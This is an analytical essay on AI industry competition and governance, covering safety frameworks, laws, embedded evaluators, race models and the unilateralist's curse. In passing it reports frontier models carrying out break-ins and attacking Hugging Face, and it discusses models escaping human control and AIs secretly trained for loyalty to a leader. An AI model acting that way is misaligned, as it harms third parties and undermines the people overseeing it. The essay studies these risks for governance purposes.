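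The argument from a fixed number of jobs does not apply to every use of AI. If every hospital's model misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient gains from the mistake. Each hospital may still be right to buy the most accurate model available, just as each firm was right to adopt the algorithm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example. A slightly less accurate model that fails on different scans would then be more useful as a check on the first model than as a replacement for it.

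Having several models is also more useful when someone can test their answers. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, a much higher share than the best single model got right. A programmer can run each model's code and keep the version that works, but a person with a legal problem has no similar way to pick the right answer out of 15.

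## Can one developer change the norms of the industry?

A developer can affect models it did not build if its rivals copy its practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top" and a main reason Anthropic exists. He expects rivals to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and to match its practices when these attract good staff. He writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

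Amodei gives no names or numbers, and his company benefits if people believe him. A rival may also have adopted the practice for its own reasons. If a government, a scandal or a third organisation was pushing all developers to adopt a practice, the fact that one adopted it first is weak evidence that it influenced the others.

| Way to influence other developers | Does it need a frontier model? | What a small nonprofit can do |
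|---|---|---|
| Show that a practice is feasible | Yes, if rivals fear losing sales or secrets | Show that it works technically |
| Supply tools and tests | No | Publish them for free |
| Give regulators a model to copy | No, though experience of running it helps | Draft standards |
| Compete for staff and customers | Mostly | Attract researchers who want to publish |
| Shame laggards | No | Publish comparisons and investigations |

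OpenAI can learn very little from Ai2's openness about what a company with a training recipe to protect would lose by publishing it, so a commercial rival's openness is a more persuasive example.

Nonprofits can shame AI companies more credibly than competitors can, because a company that criticises its rivals looks as if it is advertising. When Stanford's researchers graded companies on transparency and let them respond, the average score rose by almost 10 points. OpenAI answered detailed questions about outside testing in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), naming two government institutes and three private groups that had tested its models. But companies can ignore a survey, and most of those Stanford approached in 2025 declined to submit a report.

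### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it tried to establish a norm of caution about releasing models. In February 2019 it described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version with 124 million. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for misuse between releases. OpenAI called this approach "staged release" and hoped that other laboratories would consider it.

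Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to, partly because he didn't want to undermine a norm that might matter more for later models. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing credits. OpenAI released the full model three months later and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

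OpenAI had persuaded Leahy, but it needed to persuade everyone with $50,000 and the right skills, because a norm of holding something back fails when one capable developer ignores it. A norm of providing something, such as a safety test, can do some good even if only one developer follows it.

In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access instead. Several leading companies now do the same. They would probably have kept their weights private even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 without delay, because a company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason to keep the weights to itself.

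Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, whose volunteers set out in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. By 2022 they had released a model with 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Their tools had more influence than their attempts to match GPT-3, though the small group spread a mistake as well as a good practice. Hugging Face adopted EleutherAI's testing software for its public leaderboard. Meta trained its first Llama model partly on text from the Pile, a dataset EleutherAI had assembled. That text was a collection of pirated books, and authors later sued Meta.

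EleutherAI released its 16 Pythia models in 2023 for a narrower purpose, to let researchers compare models by size and by stage of training. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and those in the same series were trained on the same text in the same order. Ai2 later offered saved versions of Olmo for similar research. The norm of publishing everything spread among the people who gained from it. Commercial developers also use open tests and datasets, but few have adopted that norm.

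### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to take stricter precautions as its models developed more dangerous abilities, and to stop training more powerful models if it could not put those precautions in place. OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three documents have much the same structure. Each lists some dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and sets out what the developer should do if a model has them.

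OpenAI and Google would probably have published a safety policy of some kind even if Anthropic had not done so first. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center, had helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to the industry. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example more plausibly affected how soon OpenAI and Google published their policies and what form the documents took.

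Governments then brought in companies that had shown less interest. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. By December 2025, enough companies had frameworks for METR to issue an updated comparison of the frameworks' common elements.

METR's part in this suggests that an organization can have influence without being a frontier developer. METR had no model to sell, but it could supply an idea and advise several competitors at once. Anthropic's contribution, which METR could not have made, was evidence that a company raising billions would sign such a document.

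### How they weakened

In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy saying that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or its staff may have come up with the idea independently under the same competitive pressure.

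Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally. It now commits to regular risk reports, outside reviews and public safety goals, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

The argument was just as good in 2023, but the promise had since become harder to keep, because only later models were strong enough to trigger it. A rival that copies a commitment when keeping it requires no sacrifice hasn't yet shown that it accepts the norm.

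Developers still sometimes show restraint without a standing promise to do so. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after their models' break-ins during 2026. They did this when the danger was visible and had embarrassed them both, so it doesn't show whether either would stop alone because of a forecast.

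Anthropic also loosened one testing norm just before it strengthened another. Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute. Three days later, Anthropic promised permanent access to outside evaluators. The new arrangement may allow a deeper examination, but Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

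### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

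The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply, and one of its central measures is a written safety framework. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

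Lawmakers had adopted a practice that companies already followed, so it was hard for the industry to argue that the practice was impossible. The law has also remained in force as companies have lost some of their enthusiasm. In February 2026, Anthropic could drop its promise to stop training, but California law required it to keep its framework.

California, however, leaves much of the content to the developer and penalises it for breaking its own commitments, so a company takes on more legal risk the more it promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower governance framework beside its older Preparedness Framework. The older document remained, so this isn't necessarily a retreat. But a developer with two frameworks could put its firmest promises in the one that regulators are less able to enforce, so it matters which document each law covers.

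Small nonprofits largely escape these duties. The main stage of training the larger Olmo 3 took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token. That is a little over a tenth of the European threshold and just over 1% of the Californian one. Ai2 can help to write the standards, but lawmakers can learn little from its compliance about the cost to a large company.

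Anthropic has also proposed rules for governments to adopt. According to The Decoder, its 2026 proposal would require developers of the most capable models to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies, so that no company could pick a lenient one. Following such rules would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that had to start from nothing, which gives Anthropic a selfish reason to propose them. However, Anthropic would also lose the ability to choose its own evaluator.

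### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing was already common before 2026. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The new idea in September was to let evaluators work inside a company for longer, so that they could watch training, question staff and check whether the company kept its promises.

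In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of the month.

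Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. OpenAI announced four assessors in November, of which Apollo Research has published some of the fullest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
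| What the company can remove | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what employees say | No special limit announced | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |

METR's terms with Anthropic improved a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October under an earlier agreement, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. Under the new terms, it has no veto, but it decides what falls within the categories it may redact (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

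In November, METR published its conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. The report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know that some is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on what it means.

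OpenAI's programme is narrower. Transluce, a research group that studies how models behave, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than evaluation (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

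Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

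The timing and wording of Altman's pledge are unusually good evidence that Anthropic caused OpenAI to let evaluators in. He answered Anthropic's pledge within a day and promised the same "employee-like access". But both pledges came after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, which had put OpenAI under pressure to act. Mowshowitz also points out that when OpenAI announced the programme, it cited the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example best explains what OpenAI promised in September, but it explains less of what OpenAI delivered in November, when the company could meet a looser government standard and ignore the stricter one.

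The evaluators are trying to tighten that standard themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which a company makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove them. Apollo hopes developers will adopt it. Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limited its work, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Other evaluators can now cite this clause in their own negotiations.

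Cotra doubts that anyone can verify much yet. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If she is right, the industry could start routinely having evaluators on site long before they can give a reliable answer.

Money could also weaken the norm. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Its other partners include the consulting firm Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses use AI. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic expects both companies to invest at least $1 billion each in this work over five years, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and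 that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that a developer might someday buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department's classified networks on terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human involved. In January 2026 the department decided that its AI contracts should permit any lawful use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to cooperate, or to label it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage US systems.

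Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the military, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain order while it considered the case.

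Within hours of the February deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Altman said it reflected the same two concerns, but the wording OpenAI released allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the models from independently directing weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. Many users and some staff objected. OpenAI and the department then added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

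The two positions differ in who can change the limit. Anthropic wanted a restriction that would hold even if the law allowed the use. Under OpenAI's original wording on weapons, the department could loosen the restriction by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI kept some technical control, since it runs the models on its own cloud systems with its own safeguards and involves staff with security clearances. But outsiders cannot see how it uses that control.

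Whether having several developers helps protect a norm depends on how many of them have to keep it. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of refusing a government's demand, whatever the others do. With four developers, the chance that at least one refuses is 94%, but the chance that all four refuse is 6%. Having more developers therefore makes a public objection more likely, because it takes only one, and a successful boycott much less likely, because it takes all of them.

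A public objection can still have some effect. Because Anthropic refused, people compared the two companies' terms line by line, and OpenAI changed its wording within days. If a sole supplier had quietly agreed, nobody would have had a reason to look. But the department got a capable model for its classified work without accepting Anthropic's terms, and every other supplier saw what could happen to a company that refused. Competition protects a norm less well against a government than against other buyers, because a government can punish a company whose conditions it dislikes, while most customers can only buy elsewhere.

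The department's demand did not settle whether the two uses should be legal. If Congress banned them, the government could not avoid the ban by switching suppliers, and Anthropic would not need to win an argument with each new defence secretary.

Ai2 could not have taken a similar stand. It publishes Olmo under a licence that allows almost any use, so a defence ministry can download the model without asking permission. Even with a stricter licence, refusing would have had little effect, because the department had better models to choose from.

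### Does influence require being at the frontier?

Anthropic's refusal had some effect because the department was already using Claude and wanted to keep it. This supports Amodei's view that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads. He accepts that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. He also concedes the main objection, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

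A strong new model gives rivals a target to beat and shows investors what is possible. Suppose a careful company's example makes its rivals' models 20% less dangerous. A 25% increase in danger from competition with the company would cancel that benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and any larger increase would make its presence harmful overall, even before counting any danger from its own models. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei's confidence that Anthropic's record validates the strategy rests on his own judgement.

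Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Defenders of the strategy can argue from this that one company's absence barely slows the field. Critics can answer that Anthropic has since helped set the pace, and that its restraint in 2022 influenced nobody because few people knew about it.

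The redactions to METR's November assessment show a more practical problem. A company at the frontier has the evidence about risk that would be most useful to the public and other developers, but publishing some of it would help rivals build more powerful models. The further ahead Anthropic gets, the more of its safety evidence it may have to keep secret, which would weaken the influence that was supposed to justify being ahead.

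Organisations without a frontier model avoid this bargain, since they can influence the industry without leading it. METR helped to shape the safety frameworks and has examined models inside several of the largest companies, and EleutherAI's testing software reached much richer developers. But they have no right to enter the companies, so METR sees only what the companies agree to show it. Amodei now wants legislation requiring frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. If it passes, an evaluator's access will depend less on whether a safety-minded company is in the lead.

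## Do more developers make AI more dangerous?

If an accident at one AI developer could be a disaster for everyone, each new developer adds another place where one could happen. The newcomer may also push the others into cutting safety work to stay ahead.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of a race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

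A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. If e is 1, they dislike a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, while capability can add up to µ. If µ is 4, capability usually decides the race, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being slightly more reckless than the rest.

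In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

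Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, for a 50% risk, and five teams choose 0.2, for an 80% risk. The gain from cutting corners doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the loss shrinks as teams are added, because each is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong.

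### When more teams lower the risk

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less reason to take risks. In this version, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the risk of disaster when e is 0.5.

| Importance of capability (µ) | Two teams | Five teams |
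|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 72% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Five teams are safer than two when µ is above about 3.8. The most capable team always wins, and the most capable of five is rarely weak. At µ = 4, the winner takes some risk more often with five teams than with two (24% of the time, against 14%), but the risk is usually smaller.

In a third version, every team knows everyone's capability. The leader then only needs to stay ahead of the second-place team. Extra teams tend to narrow that lead, so they raise the risk.

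The model may overstate how safe a single developer would be. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so it takes every precaution and causes no disasters. A real monopolist could be careless, or mistaken about which precautions work.

### What newer models change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories in which a catastrophe at any one would ruin them all. A laboratory that speeds up earns money sooner and is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but it considers only its own share of the added danger. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that beats human scientists in every field.

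| Laboratories | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, all at the pace that maximises their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

Gan fitted the model to the 18 months and the 75% in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results are not forecasts. The comparison also assumes that a given pace of research carries the same total danger however many laboratories share it. When Gan instead gave each laboratory its own fixed danger, competitive pressure stopped rising after the third laboratory, so each one might even slow down. Total risk still rose with each added laboratory, up to five, because more were running.

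Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching AGI outweighs the expected benefit. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in the race and hope to win. In a market with few firms, giving each one more resources can make AI safer, because each can put more into both safety and speed.

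But competition does not have to end in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research gradually catches up. When the firms are equally advanced and only slightly beyond what is safe, both can be willing to pause, but if they are too far beyond it, they race. Gan, describing the model, notes that the pause is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities.

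This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which extra information makes teams less safe, because the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once. A firm that has agreed to pause needs to know whether its rival is still pausing, which is a good reason to let outside evaluators into the laboratories.

The similarity of the developers may matter as well as their number. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are alike. A developer with a different design might therefore add less to a race than another maker of ordinary language models. The paper also describes how firms can wait too long to enter because they want to learn from a rival's experiments.

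In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game don't have an engineer's responsibilities or a company's legal constraints, but the result suggests that developers trying to catch up need watching as closely as the leader.

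### One mistaken release is enough

More developers can make AI more dangerous even if none of them is trying to beat the others. Suppose several developers could each release a harmful model, and each sincerely tries to judge whether it is safe. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly decide the model is safe and release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction in which the winner is the bidder who most overestimates the item's value.

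If each of N developers independently makes the mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table uses p = 10%. In the middle column, a flawed test causes all the developers to make the mistake together 5% of the time, and separate mistakes bring each developer's total error rate to 10%.

| Developers | All mistakes independent | Some mistakes shared | Release requires a majority |
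|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 0.01% |

The overlap in AI models' errors is a reason to doubt the assumption that developers make mistakes independently. Developers that use similar tests, or ask similar models to judge the results, will tend to be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, ten developers would be no more likely than one to release a harmful model.

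Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a similar position, because it cannot recall them. GPT-2 was a milder case. One student decided to hold back his copy of the model, but this achieved little because two other people released theirs.

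The last column of the table shows how much a group decision can help. If five developers vote and accept the result, at least three must be wrong for the harmful release to go ahead. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They kept to the pause until a conference agreed on safety guidelines the following February. A vote works less well if a developer that expects to lose can ignore it.

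A developer acting alone can also correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if everyone else had decided against release. In an example with typical random errors, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four decision-makers should act only if the benefits appear to exceed zero by at least the size of a typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in every kind of decision-maker. But to make this correction, a developer must estimate how many others could make the same release, which is hard when research is secret.

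Having more developers helps when it takes only one to do some good. Suppose a widely used method has a dangerous flaw, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of finding it and warning the public. The chance of a warning is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. If the developers share blind spots, it is less likely that at least one of them will give a warning, and also less likely that at least one will release something harmful.

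Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people acting alone have often done good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, defends such action more broadly.

A false alarm wastes time and may damage a company's reputation, but others can investigate and correct it. Nobody can correct the release of dangerous weights in the same way. Society could therefore gain from having many organisations able to warn about a model and few able to release one. METR, for example, examines frontier models but has none of its own to release.

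### Should there be only one project?

Merging all the developers into one would end the race between them and leave only one organisation able to make a mistaken release. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this idea for the United States and its allies. It concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

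A single project would have no rival with both the expertise to discover wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Someone inside could secretly train its AI to be loyal to a particular leader, and few outsiders could tell. The project would also work closely with the US government, which would remove another independent centre of power. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to take permanent control of the country.

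Ordinary users would also lose out under a single project, because it could keep its best systems for itself, while a company with competitors has to sell them fairly soon and at a reasonable price. The project's founders could require it to share access, but Forethought points out that such a rule is easier to abandon than competition, especially once the project has become very powerful.

The safety benefits of merging the West's AI projects into one are also uncertain. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulators can restrain several companies without merging them. Pooling the West's computing power might give it a longer lead over China and more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause development.

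A single project could also make a model's weights harder to steal, because there would be fewer security systems to defend and more government help in defending them. But it would be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks governments could help several companies reach the same standard of security, but says it isn't expert in this area and could be wrong.

Whether having more developers is more dangerous depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose that merging the projects would halve the chance of a catastrophe but add a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Merging would then be worthwhile only if the original chance of catastrophe was above 10%. Forethought's writers put the risk from AI with the wrong aims below 10%. Someone who believed the 75% in Gan's scenario could accept everything they say about power and still want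 a single project.

The danger also depends on whether other developers could contain a disaster. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, so no other laboratory can help afterwards. If a faulty AI did damage more slowly, rivals might notice the fault and build defences against it. A world that depended on one system would have nothing to replace it with, so one error could be decisive.

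### A shared laboratory or shared limits

A joint international laboratory could end the race without giving one country control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, which overlaps with proposals for a CERN for AI. Its note *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, though Forethought describes the work as unfinished. Partner governments would have reason to watch one another, a check that a national project lacks. But they could also agree to keep the AI from everyone else.

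In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and stronger corporate governance, with shareholders from many countries. This would share the profits more widely, at least among people with money to invest, but it would not necessarily share control. For example, anyone who can buy listed American shares can now own part of Anthropic, but its founders hold just over half of the general vote.

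Society could also keep several developers and limit them all in the same way. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

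Gan's model gives some support to a common limit on speed. In the model, a rule that slows all three laboratories by up to 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Gan thinks the September White House accord would not slow laboratories, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Requiring every laboratory in the model to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, without a slowdown, lowers the chance only to 54%, partly because safer models make racing more attractive.

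Companies may want regulation for selfish as well as public-spirited reasons. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's point that a limit shared by all firms protects each one from having to neglect safety to keep up. That makes a company's call for regulation more believable, though the limit may still burden its rivals more.

### Does it matter who joins?

A developer that isn't trying to lead adds little to a race. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every developer's capability is public, the winner's precautions depend only on its lead over second place, so a nonprofit in fifth place doesn't affect them. Ai2's Olmo models are so far behind the frontier that no leading company is likely to shorten its safety tests because of them, and LawZero isn't trying to build the kind of agent that companies are racing to sell.

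A nonprofit that does try to lead, as OpenAI did at first, can put competitive pressure on other developers, because a company about to lose its lead takes little comfort in its rival having no shareholders.

A strong but cautious newcomer might slow other developers down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances. It offers a safer route to AGI, and it can also encourage private firms to be more careful, because firms in their model slow down when a rival credibly promises to go slowly.

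Gan is less optimistic. When one of N laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too only if the commercial prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The multiple is 0 with two laboratories, so the other always slows, but it rises to 3 with three laboratories and 15 with five. One careful developer therefore has less influence on its rivals' speed in a crowded industry, unless a rule binds them as well.

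Open releases are a separate risk, because a nonprofit that stays out of the race can still publish a model that it cannot take back. The added danger depends on what people can already download. Olmo 3 probably gives criminals little that they lacked, because the weights of Alibaba's similar model are also public. A nonprofit could help them far more by publishing the weights of a frontier model.

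The newcomer's judgement matters too. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A sixth developer with a 1% chance of making the mistake barely changes this, but one with a 50% chance raises it to 70%. A nonprofit committed to publishing everything could resemble either newcomer, depending on whether it is willing to make exceptions.

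Publishing research can also slow a race. Gan uses a model to show that if every laboratory published its advances immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Ai2 comes close to this kind of openness, but the result requires the leading companies to publish immediately too. The model also leaves out the help that immediate publication would give foreign rivals.

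### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Under the Charter, a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details worked out case by case.

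The clause deals with the most dangerous part of a race, when two developers are close to the finish and either could lose by delaying. It also lets many developers explore different ideas first and combine only near the end. But OpenAI would have to decide that its rival was careful enough and more likely to succeed, and it has a strong reason not to. If two developers were almost level, each could believe that the other should stop.

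The promise also works better if other developers make it, because, like a boycott, it can fail if one developer doesn't take part. If each of a leader's four rivals has an independent 90% chance of standing down, the chance that all four do is only 66%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can spoil a plan that needs everyone.

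The clause is still formally in place. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have dropped it by default, according to Not For Private Gain, but the 2025 settlement required the company to adopt the whole Charter. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention in them of stepping aside for another project. Instead, OpenAI says it may need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

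In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it had prepared to carry it out. OpenAI might prepare by naming who decides that the trigger has been met and planning what would happen to its customers, staff and computing contracts. The promise would have been much easier to keep in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no outside shareholders. The company's directors must now ignore shareholders' returns when making safety decisions, but OpenAI hasn't said whether a decision to stop competing would count as a safety decision.

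If OpenAI kept its promise, it would add its staff and computing power to the project most likely to build AGI. That would make the last stage less of a race, but it would also give one developer more power when outside checks on it mattered most. The clause doesn't specify who would control the combined project or which outsiders could still test its AI.
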